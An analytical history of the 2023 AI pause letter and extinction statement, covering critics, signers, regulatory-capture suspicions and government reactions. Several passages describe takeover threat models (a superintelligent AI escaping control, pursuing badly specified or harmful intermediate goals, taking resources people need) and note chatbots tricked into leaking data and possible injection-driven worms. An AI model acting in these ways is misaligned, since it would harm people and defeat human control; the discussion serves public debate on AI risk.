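Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote the most detailed criticism. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they agreed that misinformation, safety and the effect on jobs were three of the main risks of AI. But they objected that for each risk, the letter described a speculative danger and left out the harm already being done.

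The letter asks whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that getting people to see disinformation had always been harder than writing it. Open models good enough to write propaganda had been available for some time, but the two had not seen any prominent campaigns that used such models. They were more worried about ordinary people trusting a system that produces plausible text without being trained to tell the truth. The technology site CNET, for example, used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them.

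They also thought fear of propagandists gave companies an excuse for secrecy. OpenAI had cited this kind of misuse when it declined to explain how it built GPT-4.

On jobs, Narayanan and Kapoor accused the institute of believing OpenAI's publicity. To support its claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", the letter cites OpenAI's own paper on GPT-4, which reported high marks in exams for lawyers and doctors. Success in an exam designed for humans is weak evidence of how useful a machine would be in a law firm or a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to shift power from workers to companies instead of abolishing work. Companies had already built image generators from artists' work without paying them, and had paid people less than $2 an hour to filter toxic material out of ChatGPT. A pause on new models would help neither group, but a tax on AI companies to fund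 the arts might help the artists.

The third danger in the letter was the loss of control of civilisation. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that people should think about AI's long-term effects, but complained that "sci-fi worries" had drawn resources away from security. Users had already tricked almost every released chatbot into leaking confidential details. Once companies connected chatbots to email and other software, even chatbots no stronger than GPT-4, an attacker might use the same tricks to steal personal data, shut down systems or spread a worm across the internet.

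These are good criticisms of the letter's text. The point about exams is sound, but the one about propaganda is weaker, because it relies on nobody having noticed a big campaign by March 2023. That is thin evidence about what people would do with better models. The institute's FAQs also mention both kinds of information harm, saying that malicious people can misuse AI and that ordinary consumers "might be misled, or worse, by their output".

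The argument that existing chatbots are insecure is compatible with the letter, which asked the companies to spend the pause making existing systems safer and more robust.

Narayanan and Kapoor also rejected the proposed pause. They thought the institute had a "containment mindset" borrowed from nuclear weapons and human cloning. But many people already knew how to build language models, which cost far less than nuclear weapons and were quickly getting cheaper. A compressed version of Meta's LLaMA model, roughly as capable as GPT-3, could run on a 2020 laptop. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred to regulate AI through product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for a search engine and a medical adviser.

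The laptop example is a weak argument against a six-month pause, because nobody was training anything stronger than GPT-4 on a laptop. It is a better argument against a long pause, because if costs keep falling, more and more people will be able to exceed any fixed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that making models bigger was no longer the main way to make them more useful. The companies' spending over the following year suggests they disagreed.

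In a tweet quoted by Techdirt, Narayanan said there were "valid long-term concerns" but that people had repeatedly used them "to divert attention from present harms".

### Altman, Hoffman and the companies

The companies were more guarded than the academics. An Anthropic spokesperson told Kahn that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety, a response that neither endorsed nor rejected the letter. Mollman (2023) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, discussed the letter on a podcast but would not commit his company to a pause.

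Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the letter on 13 April by video at an MIT event. Business Insider quotes him as saying, "There's parts of the thrust that I really agree with." But he objected that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023). He also repeated OpenAI's denial that it was training GPT-5, which Gizmodo reported under the headline *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*.

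Altman's objection appears to be about the letter's wording, and he had a point. Even when the institute suggested measuring a system's power by computation, it didn't set a numerical threshold that a company could comply with.

Altman's objection to the pause letter was probably not only about its wording. Seven weeks after criticising it, he signed the extinction statement, and Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that the statement's 22 words hardly contained more nuance. In his defence, a text needs technical detail only if it calls for action, and the extinction statement didn't. But this also means that the text he criticised was the one that made a demand on his company.

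Sam Altman had already acknowledged that AI could be dangerous. In February 2023, a month before the letter, he wrote that some people in the field think the risks of human-level AI are fictitious, but that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) quoted this the day after the letter came out.

Reid Hoffman objected to the proposed pause and to the people promoting it. He co-founded LinkedIn and the AI company Inflection, so he had a commercial interest in whether AI development was paused. In September 2023 he told Axios that the letter was virtue signalling and told an audience at CogX, a technology festival in London, that a blanket pause was "anti-humanist". City AM's *Linkedin founder slams efforts to rein in AI as 'anti-humanist'* reports that he resented the idea that only people who wanted a pause cared about humanity. He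 thought AI would do people a great deal of good, so delaying it would hurt them.

He compared AI to the car. The first carmakers knew nothing about safety belts or crumple zones, he said, and if people had refused to drive until cars had both, "we would've all arrived here in horses and carriages". He also mocked the idea that "you're going to issue a letter and every human being is going to stop", according to Business Insider.

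Neither remark fits the letter very well. The institute asked only a few companies to stop, and its request did not affect existing products. In terms of Hoffman's comparison, everyone could have kept driving while a few manufacturers waited six months before building a faster car.

The charge of virtue signalling is better supported, since many of the early signers who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec had not expected a pause. But they hoped their signal would change what other people did, whereas "virtue signalling" usually means trying to look good.

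### LeCun and Ng

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The letter launched with some false signatures, including his and Chinese president Xi Jinping's. LeCun in fact disagreed with the letter, and on 7 April he and Andrew Ng, the machine-learning teacher, held an online discussion advertised as *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). Ng had already called the moratorium "a terrible idea" on Twitter.

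LeCun and Ng rejected the letter's central fear, unlike the critics who objected mainly to its emphasis. LeCun had "no question" that machines would match or surpass people in every domain within a few decades, but he thought they were nowhere near it yet. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while no company had built a fully self-driving car. A language model needed to train on about a trillion words, which would take a person 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day. He said people thought GPT-4 was intelligent because they mistake fluency for intelligence. In the transcript *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, he considered most discussion of how to make human-level AI safe premature, since nobody can design seat belts for a car that doesn't exist.

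He also doubted that advanced AI would want to take over. He argued that humans want to dominate each other because we are a social species, and that a machine would have no such drive unless somebody gave it one. He found it very unlikely that people could be clever enough to build a superintelligent system but not clever enough to give it good objectives.

A reader commenting under the transcript gave the standard reply that a powerful system could destroy everything of value by accident while pursuing some harmless-sounding goal, without wanting power for its own sake. This answers LeCun's point about domination but not his point about objectives, since a machine with well-designed objectives wouldn't do that either. So LeCun and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether engineers would know how to specify and instil good objectives by the time they needed to. LeCun expected that they would,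 while Yudkowsky thought that nobody knew how or was on course to find out.

Ng's main argument against the pause was that it would delay useful applications in education and healthcare and achieve very little. If human-level AI was 50 years away, he found it hard to see how stopping for six months would help. The argument depends on Ng's forecast, because six months is 1% of 50 years but 10% of five, and the people who wrote the letter expected human-level AI much sooner.

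He also thought a pause was unworkable. He said competing companies would not stop voluntarily, and forcing them to stop would be "terrible innovation policy" because governments would be blocking a technology they didn't understand. The institute agreed that companies would not stop on their own, which is why it appealed to governments.

Ng rejected the institute's comparison with the Asilomar conference. Biologists in the 1970s were working with viruses that could have escaped, and no government can switch off a pathogen once it has spread. He saw no realistic risk of AI escaping, and said that governments could order companies to shut down their servers. But in the same conversation LeCun predicted that useful language models would soon run on phones, and shutting down a data centre would not stop those.

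Neither man opposed all regulation. LeCun supported regulating products that could endanger the public, as governments do with drugs and aircraft, but not research and development. He said that restricting research smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism", and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's suppression of the printing press. But he also said that OpenAI no longer did research in this sense, because it developed products, mostly for Microsoft, and kept its methods secret. By that description, a pause on GPT-4's successor would have restricted product development, so his defence of open research doesn't really apply to it. The remaining disagreement is about timing, since LeCun wanted regulators to judge a finished product and the institute wanted outsiders to check the plans before training began.

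When an audience member asked what would justify a pause, LeCun said that if a small trial of a product revealed real harm, its makers should stop deploying it, but nobody should ban all AI research. Early cars had poor brakes and no seat belts, and people added safety features as they learned what went wrong. Hoffman made the same argument. It assumes that the first serious failure will be small enough to learn from, which has been true of nearly all technologies. Yudkowsky's case rests on the claim that superintelligence would be an exception.

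When asked why he and Bengio disagreed, LeCun, who has known Bengio since the 1980s, attributed the disagreement to politics. He said Bengio saw danger in companies controlling the technology for profit, while he thought such companies needed to be controlled but were not intrinsically bad. This explanation matches some of what Bengio wrote when he signed the letter, but omits his point about how capable chatbots had become.

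### Yudkowsky, who wanted far more

Yudkowsky's essay for TIME appeared on 29 March, the same day as the letter. He wrote that a six-month moratorium "would be better than no moratorium" and that he respected everyone who had signed. He said he had not signed because the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the Future of Life Institute was focused on the wrong threshold, AI that could compete with humans. He thought the important question was what would happen once AI became smarter than humans, a line a company might cross without noticing. Under anything like current conditions, he expected the result to be that "literally everyone on Earth will die". In his view, such an AI could kill people without hating them, because it would have its own goals and no concern for human life, and could use the atoms in their bodies for something else.

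He then argued that six months could not fix this. Researchers had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to GPT-4, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. In most fields people can fail and try again, he argued, but nobody would be left to try again if the first superhuman AI killed everyone. He said OpenAI planned to have a future AI work out how to make AI safe, and DeepMind had no plan.

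Yudkowsky and Ng both rejected the six-month pause partly because they thought it was trivially short compared with the 30 years of work ahead. Ng concluded that the companies should carry on, while Yudkowsky concluded that they should stop indefinitely.

He wanted the halt to be worldwide, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the large clusters of chips used for training, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a system, lowering the cap as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

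This last proposal got a lot of attention, and Yudkowsky clarified it on 30 and 31 March. He wrote that countries should be willing to bomb the data centre by conventional means even if its owner threatened to retaliate with nuclear weapons, but that he was not calling for the first use of nuclear weapons. He gave Israel's 1981 strike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He thought that all laws ultimately rest on force and that it was more honest to admit this. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

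Some of the sharpest replies to Yudkowsky came from people who shared his worry. On the Effective Altruism Forum, under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter expected the essay to fail and to cost AI safety researchers their credibility with sympathetic people in the industry. Another, who put the chance of catastrophe below 20%, argued that risking nuclear war is "absolutely insane" at those odds but makes sense if the chance is above 99%. Others defended him, saying that if AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, governments should treat it at least as strictly, and that he was unusual only in saying so openly. In response to the examples of Israeli airstrikes, one commenter noted that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, which would not be true of a strike on China.

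The institute agreed that six months was too short for the governance work, but thought that a pause could "help channel the political will" for it. Yudkowsky worried that it would do the opposite. He had heard that when people outside the industry learn about the risk of extinction, some say that maybe nobody should build such an AI. He thought that this reaction was sane, and that people who had it deserved to hear how bad things were, "and not be told that a six-month moratorium is going to fix it".

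### Why a missing name did not mean "AI is safe"

Yudkowsky didn't sign the letter, although he thought it was an improvement and expected AI to kill everyone. Moshe Vardi signed it despite disagreeing with almost every line. Whether someone signed is therefore an unreliable measure of how alarmed they were about AI.

Yudkowsky is an extreme case, but it would be a mistake to read nearly any refusal in this section as a lack of concern about AI. Gebru and her co-authors thought that AI companies were already doing serious harm. Narayanan feared that badly secured chatbots would let attackers into people's email and bank accounts. Altman ran his company on the stated assumption that the risks were existential. Bill Gates, Geoffrey Hinton, Scott Aaronson and Zvi Mowshowitz also did not sign in March, but all four later signed the warning about extinction. Of the critics discussed here, Hoffman,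 LeCun and Ng came closest to thinking that there was little to fear. Even so, Ng considered bias and the concentration of power real problems, and LeCun wanted governments to regulate AI products as they regulate drugs.

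## The May 2023 extinction statement: how company heads and academics came to sign together

David Krueger, who proposed the extinction statement, was a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge and had worried about the risk for a decade. He told the Canadian committee that in 2012 he took Geoffrey Hinton's online course on deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks, and realised that the method might produce superintelligent AI within a few decades. He went to Montreal to study under Yoshua Bengio, hoping that the experts would have good reasons not to be concerned, but found that "nobody was really thinking about it".

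In 2023 the AI researcher David Krueger suggested asking people to sign a single sentence instead of a letter, so that more of them could agree. Critics had objected to many parts of the pause letter, from its footnotes to the length of the pause, and some of those critics were themselves worried about extinction. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which published the sentence, told Fortune that with a longer text "people might object to small details".

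### What a signer agreed to

The signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Nearly every phrase in the statement leaves room for disagreement.

Mitigating a risk only means reducing it, so a company that halves the risk and then builds the system anyway has arguably complied. "Extinction from AI" could mean that a machine escapes human control and kills everyone, or that a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a virus. "A global priority" leaves room for other priorities and makes no particular government or company responsible. The statement also gives no date, so people could sign it whether they expected superintelligence in five years or in eighty.

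The one-sentence statement allowed people with very different views on AI to sign together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who two months earlier had wanted governments to shut down every large training cluster, signed alongside Sam Altman, whose company depended on one. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who had complained about the Future of Life Institute's use of her research in the pause letter, also signed. She thought AI could contribute to a catastrophe without reaching human-level intelligence, and the statement was consistent with that view.

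The statement ranks AI risk "alongside" nuclear war as a priority, which doesn't imply that the two dangers are equally likely or deserve equal spending. One supporter said at the launch that governments handle pandemics and nuclear weapons rather badly, so treating AI the same way would not be very reassuring. Other supporters discussed why climate change was missing, and several thought the omission wise because the comparison might have annoyed both the left and the right in America.

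The Center for AI Safety's publicity made stronger claims than the statement itself. The center headed its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* quotes Hendrycks as saying that AI "poses serious risks of human extinction". Many signers presumably believed both claims, but neither was in the statement they signed. Someone who put the risk at one in ten thousand could have signed it while disagreeing with the headline.

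### The signers, by employer and by field

The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, a sensible precaution after false names appeared on the pause letter. A copy of the Center for AI Safety list from 31 May, the day after the launch, begins with 376 names. The table sorts those people by the first employer each gave.

| Employer | Signers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and academies | 258 | 69% |
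| Google, including Google DeepMind | 37 | 10% |
| OpenAI | 15 | 4% |
| Anthropic | 8 | 2% |
| Microsoft | 2 | Under 1% |
| Everyone else (other companies, charities, politicians, artists) | 56 | 15% |

A few of these classifications are debatable, but academics outnumbered the four companies' staff by about four to one. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, made a chart to show that most signers were academics.

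Readers understandably got a different impression. The organisers put the famous names first, and 15 of the first 40 people on the list worked for those four companies, more than twice the companies' share of the whole list. Roose described the signers as more than 350 "executives, researchers and engineers working in A.I.", under a headline about industry leaders. But the list also included astronomers, a professor of music, and the singer Grimes.

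Hinton and Bengio were listed first. Below them were Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and more than 100 other professors in the field. The press release mentioned three Turing Award winners, but the third, Martin Hellman, won his for cryptography, and the center classed him as a "notable figure", not an AI scientist. Most of the other academics worked outside AI. Their signatures show that the worry had spread beyond computer science, but are not much evidence about how neural networks will behave.

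Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed as heads of their companies. So did Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and a senior vice-president of Google, James Manyika. The chief executives of Microsoft and Google, Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai, did not. Many of the less senior company signers worked on safety. Jan Leike at OpenAI and Rohin Shah at Google DeepMind, for example, led teams that tried to make AI systems do what people intend. These employees stood to benefit if people took the risk seriously, but many of them had probably chosen the job because they already took it seriously themselves.

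The signers came from more than two dozen countries, including Russia, India, Pakistan and Brazil, according to the Center for AI Safety. The Chinese academics matter most, because people who oppose slowing AI development in America often argue that China would carry on. Ya-Qin Zhang, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, was seventh on the list, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was twelfth. Neither could speak for the Chinese government, but their signatures show that the worry extended beyond the West.

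Well-known philosophers signed, including David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett, who had spent decades disagreeing about consciousness. Signatories who had worked on older dangers included Angela Kane, once the United Nations' top disarmament official; Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University; and Bill McKibben, one of America's best-known environmental campaigners.

The list kept growing after the launch. Bill Gates had joined by 2 June. A 2024 copy of the Center for AI Safety's list adds Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress; Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission; the philosopher Peter Singer; and employees of the Chinese companies SenseTime and ByteDance. It also includes two of Elon Musk's co-founders at xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, although Musk did not sign. The center had stressed that Meta's leaders were missing, but one research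 scientist at Meta AI later signed.

### What the signers said they meant

People who explained their signatures described different dangers. Hinton had recently told the New York Times that it was hard to see how to stop "bad actors" from using AI for bad things. Krueger mainly fears the AI systems themselves. He told the committee that developers can instil goals in an AI only approximately, and that even a small error might lead a superintelligent system to take the resources people need to survive.

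Bengio thought both could happen. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) summarised four ways he thought an AI might come to act against human interests. A malicious person could tell it to. Its designers could specify a goal badly, so that it pursued something they did not want. It could adopt intermediate goals that helped it do its job but caused unacceptable harm to people. And competition between AI systems could favour the selfish ones, as natural selection does among animals. He wanted more research on safety and, for now, a ban on AI systems that act in the real world. Altman's company was selling plug-ins that let ChatGPT send emails and make purchases, so he and Bengio can hardly have meant the same thing by "mitigation".

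McKibben signed largely because of his experience with climate change. When Fortune asked why he would risk drawing attention away from the climate, he replied that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and was "always hopeful that we might actually address one of these challenges" in time. The security expert Bruce Schneier soon had second thoughts about signing because he had focused more on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war than on the word "extinction".

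McKibben's answer is also relevant to the most common complaint about the statement, that it would distract people from the harm AI was already doing. Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, so the choice was "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" He named bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among the urgent problems. The center endorsed some proposals from AI ethics researchers in its newsletter the following week and argued that the same rules could deal with present and future risks.

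For example, the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, wanted developers to be legally liable for harm their systems caused. A company that could be sued for infringing copyright or for helping somebody make a chemical weapon would have a reason to prevent both. The institute also wanted people to be able to override an AI's decisions. This would help someone refused a loan by a biased system, and might also help stop a system pursuing a dangerous goal.

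This works well for moderate harms but less well for extinction. Liability deters companies by making them pay afterwards, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. An override is useful only while people can still control the system, and Krueger doubts they could control a superintelligent one. The overlap is still worth having, because the same rules might prevent smaller accidents that would otherwise grow into larger ones.

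Hendrycks's answer is also about what societies can do, whereas the critics, as with the pause letter, were complaining about where attention would actually go. The statement's preamble mentions "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks", but newspapers quoted the sentence below it. David Meyer, who covered the launch for Fortune, was more worried that AI would damage society gradually, as he thought social media had, and complained that "this statement doesn't even go there".

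### Did the company heads sign for publicity or power?

Other critics doubted that the company heads were sincere, and some thought they were advertising. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) recalled an argument by its columnist Brian Merchant that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power was good marketing for an executive like Altman, since it implied that the software was powerful enough to be worth buying. Wong (2023), in *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, called the signers "merchants of artificial intelligence" who were warning about "the existential might of their products". Emily Bender thought they wanted to divert attention from data theft and wasted energy. In a tweet quoted by Goudarzi (2023), she compared them to the villains in *Scooby-Doo*, who dress up as monsters to hide what they are really doing.

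A more specific suspicion was regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. A large company persuades a government that its product is dangerous, and the government then demands licences, tests and paperwork. These cost a small firm nearly as much as a big one, so the large company can easily afford them but its future competitors can't.

Some evidence supported this suspicion. Two weeks before the statement, Altman had told a Senate committee that AI needed regulation, and he supported licences for companies that build the most capable models. A few days later, he and two colleagues proposed an international agency for AI, modelled on the one that monitors nuclear power. TechSpot reported that some people thought Altman only wanted to hold back his rivals. Facebook had once asked for regulation too, and was included when governments wrote the rules. The technology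 writer Alex Kantrowitz pointed out that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque and speculated that its campaign might be connected with the executives' requests. The center did not immediately reply when the Los Angeles Times asked who funded it.

Self-interest is a good explanation for why the company heads signed this text and not the pause letter. As Meyer wrote, the extinction statement "bigs up the perceived power of the technology" without limiting what they could do next. It also came out after executives had spent several weeks touring the world's capitals asking for limited regulation. During the same period Altman threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe because he thought the European Union's draft AI law went too far, though he soon softened the threat. He could have acted this way because he wanted only convenient regulation or because he sincerely thought the European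 rules were badly designed.

A desire for publicity or regulatory capture doesn't explain when these people started worrying. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He can't have written that to get a licensing scheme in 2023. A cynic could still reply that fear of dangerous AI later helped him found OpenAI, which he presented as the safe alternative.

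The advertising theory also fits the rest of the industry poorly. If talk of extinction sold AI, other executives should have joined in, but most of them played down the danger. Nadella told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon both dismissed the danger. Jensen Huang told The New Yorker that he had never worried about the technology at all, and his company, Nvidia, sells most of the chips used to train AI systems and probably gained more from the boom than any other. The theory is wrong about the industry but may be partly right about OpenAI, which was a much younger company in a hurry to attract money and engineers.

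Companies that want to influence regulation usually use other arguments. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found that the narratives most often used to justify capture were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that it harms the national interest. None of these requires anyone to believe that AI could cause extinction, and the first two are hard to combine with a warning that the product might kill everybody. The 17 AI policy experts interviewed for another study mostly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. But in 15 of the interviews, they also described companies steering policymakers towards some problems and away from others, which is close to what Bender suspected.

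In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed binding safety rules on developers of the largest models. OpenAI and Google opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Their opposition would be odd if they wanted strict rules to keep out smaller competitors, though the bill's burden would have fallen mostly on large companies like them. It fits better with a simpler self-interest, in which a company says it takes the danger seriously but resists laws that would bind it.

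### The reply that most signers were academics

Defenders of the statement answered that a professor of philosophy has no AI company to protect, and they were right about most of the signatories. A wish to market ChatGPT cannot explain why 258 academics signed. Krueger, who had the idea for the statement, has since asked for policies that would ruin the companies whose heads signed it. He suggested to the Canadian committee that one simple way to stop the race would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

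But not all academics are disinterested. Samuel Bowman worked at both New York University and Anthropic, Roger Grosse at both the University of Toronto and Anthropic, and Elad Hazan at both Princeton and Google DeepMind. All three count as academics in the table. Other professors depend on companies for grants, computing power or jobs for their students. One commenter at the time suggested a less obvious motive, that signing a statement about a distant catastrophe is easier for researchers than changing how they work now.

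The reply also doesn't show why Altman signed. People without his interests reached a similar conclusion, which is a good reason to take the conclusion seriously, but he might have signed the statement for a worse reason. The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances of this kind "bootleggers and Baptists". Both groups supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists because they sincerely disapproved of drinking and the bootleggers because they profited when the laws got rid of their legal competitors.

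Altman told an interviewer in November 2023 that he did not expect AI to wipe everyone out and thought "it's going to be great". A blog post he published in September 2024 about the future of AI doesn't mention extinction. Neither he nor Hassabis nor Amodei signed the superintelligence statement in 2025. Altman's opinion may have changed as he saw how the models behaved, or he may have found that investors and customers preferred optimism. The signatures have become something of an embarrassment for all three, so if the statement was meant as advertising, it did not work very well. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* noted that they had voluntarily put their own product in the same category as nuclear war, and that AI founders now "seem baffled when people take them at their word".

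### How governments reacted

A few months before the statement, White House press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre laughed when a reporter asked whether AI might kill everyone. When reporters asked her about the statement, she replied seriously that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time, and that to seize its opportunities "we must first mitigate its risks". Zvi Mowshowitz was delighted and wrote in *AI #14* (2023) that this time "no one laughed". Jean-Pierre's tone had changed, but she did not say that she believed in the risk of extinction or promise to do anything about it.

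The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, also pointed in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* to the Biden administration's new plan for AI research. The plan called for work on the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. This was a more substantial commitment than an answer at a press conference. But the White House published the plan on 23 May, a week before the statement, so the signatures can't have caused it. Officials were already becoming more interested in the subject by then.

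Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this." He had also told AI companies that they needed guardrails to make development safe. On 7 June, eight days after the statement, his government announced the international AI safety summit that it held at Bletchley Park in November. The idea was probably older, since governments rarely plan a summit in eight days, but the list of signatories made it easy to justify because Sunak could say that the people building the technology were worried too.

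The organisers released the statement on the day American and European officials met in Sweden to discuss technology and trade, including the regulation of AI. The European Union's industry commissioner, Thierry Breton, was due to meet Altman in San Francisco in June to discuss how OpenAI would comply with the EU's planned AI law. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the whole statement to the European Parliament in her annual address. She then proposed an international panel on AI, similar to the one that advises governments on climate change.

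## Who refused the extinction statement, and the letters they signed instead

Yann LeCun did not sign the extinction statement, although his fellow Turing Award winners, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, headed the list of signers. Mobile World Live noted that he had recently tweeted that the usual reaction of AI researchers to "these prophecies of doom is face palming". By mid-June he was calling the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, contrasted that remark with a survey of chief executives who were much more worried.

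Most of the other missing names are harder to interpret. The table lists a missing name as a refusal only if the person publicly disputed the statement or its purpose.

| Missing at the launch | Public position | Refusal or absence |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | The threat is ridiculous | Refusal |
| Andrew Ng | Could not see how AI would cause extinction | Refusal |
| Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan | The risk may be real but is not a global priority | Refusal |
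| Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender | The warning distracts from harm that companies are doing now | Refusal |
| Meta | Had played down fears about AI | Absence |
| Gary Marcus | Wanted more regulation of AI | Absence |
| Elon Musk | Had signed the pause letter | Absence |
| Nick Bostrom | Wrote *Superintelligence*, a well-known book on the danger | Absence |

The Decoder noted that Marcus had not signed, although he had just asked the US Senate for more regulation. In October he signed a letter calling for an international treaty on AI safety, and PR Newswire's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023) lists him beside Bengio. A treaty is a much bigger demand than anything in the extinction statement, so his absence in May is weak evidence that he was unconcerned. He may have disliked the word "extinction", or nobody may have asked him to sign. Pixel Envy's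 *A.I. Developers Say Their Product Creates a 'Risk of Extinction'* pointed out that Musk had not endorsed the statement either, though two months earlier he had signed a text with far greater demands.

Meta had a commercial reason not to sign. It released its LLaMA models openly, and a government that took the risk of extinction seriously might restrict models that nobody can recall. But LeCun had made the same arguments in his April discussion with Ng, and Meta evidently did not stop all its staff from signing. A later copy of the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories includes two Meta employees, a research scientist and a director of marketing science, both classed by the center as AI scientists.

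Ng explained himself at more length in *Existential Risk*. He cited Chris Manning, a computer scientist at Stanford, who thought that a large, quiet majority of people in AI build useful software and do not share the views of "the loud AI Safety crowd". Manning may have been right, but Ng gave no survey to support him. The organisers of the extinction statement had claimed nearly the opposite, that many researchers were privately worried and found it hard to say so, and researchers' silence is equally consistent with both claims.

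Ng also liked the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that every new technology causes a moral panic. People once feared that elevators would cause brain fever, and called the car "the devil wagon". These examples show that people can be frightened of harmless things, but they can't show how often alarms are false, because they leave out justified alarms such as those about nuclear weapons.

AI ethics researchers objected more to the forecast's effect on public debate than to the forecast itself. Gebru complained that the people warning about machines acting on their own were the same people who had put billions of dollars into the companies building them. She and the philosopher Émile Torres also traced the statement to a group of futurist movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, that they call TESCREAL. Sarah Myers West, who helped run the AI Now Institute, told ABC News that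 much of the talk was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis". The AI Now Institute excerpted the article in *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023).

The refusals did not closely follow professional lines. Marian Croak, who led Google's centre for responsible AI, signed, as did the ethics lead for Google Photos. Bengio and Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, signed, but two core members of the same institute, Lajoie and Sridhar, co-wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which argued against making extinction a global priority. Not every head of an AI company saw an advantage in warning about extinction. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, thought debating it was an absurd use of the public's attention.

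### Is extinction urgent?

The fullest argument against the statement appeared on the day of its launch. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accepted that recent progress might have made it more likely that a future AI would go rogue and wipe out humanity, but denied that preventing this was a global priority. Lazar is a philosopher, Howard co-founded the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, and Narayanan had already criticised the pause letter.

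Lazar and his colleagues defined global priorities as the most important and most urgent problems that humanity faces. COVID-19 was still spreading, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had created a danger of nuclear war, and climate change had very probably begun. They asked whether extinction from AI was equally pressing. If the signers thought that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they argued, the company heads should shut their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. But if runaway AI was some way off and needed a scientific advance that nobody could foresee, harm already under way should come first. They suspected that most signers held the second view.

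Their definition is stricter than the statement's wording, which is only "a" global priority. A distant danger can also be urgent if the remedy takes a long time to prepare. If dangerous AI is 20 years away and making it safe takes 25, the work should have started five years ago.

A better argument for putting present harms first is that researchers have limited time and money. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) made this argument two years later. A team that spends a year on extinction risk can't spend that year on biased software, unless the same work helps with both.

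Soroush Pour, a technologist on sabbatical to study the risk, replied to the essay on 1 June that many experts did think the problem was urgent. Demis Hassabis expected human-level AI within a decade, Hinton within 20 years, and Sam Altman in the first half of the century. Pour added that making such systems safe might be the hardest problem humanity had ever faced. The forecasts add something the essay left out, since someone who expects dangerous AI in ten years fits neither of its two descriptions. But human-level AI need not be runaway AI, and three famous people are a poor sample of several hundred signers. The statement gives no date, so neither side could use the list to settle how urgent the signers thought the problem was.

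Pour responded to the demand that worried companies shut down by arguing that a less careful company would take over the lead. He compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither defected. He wanted an international body like the one that monitors nuclear power. His argument explains why a frightened company might not stop alone, but not why it would oppose a law that also bound its rivals, as OpenAI and Google did in California in 2024.

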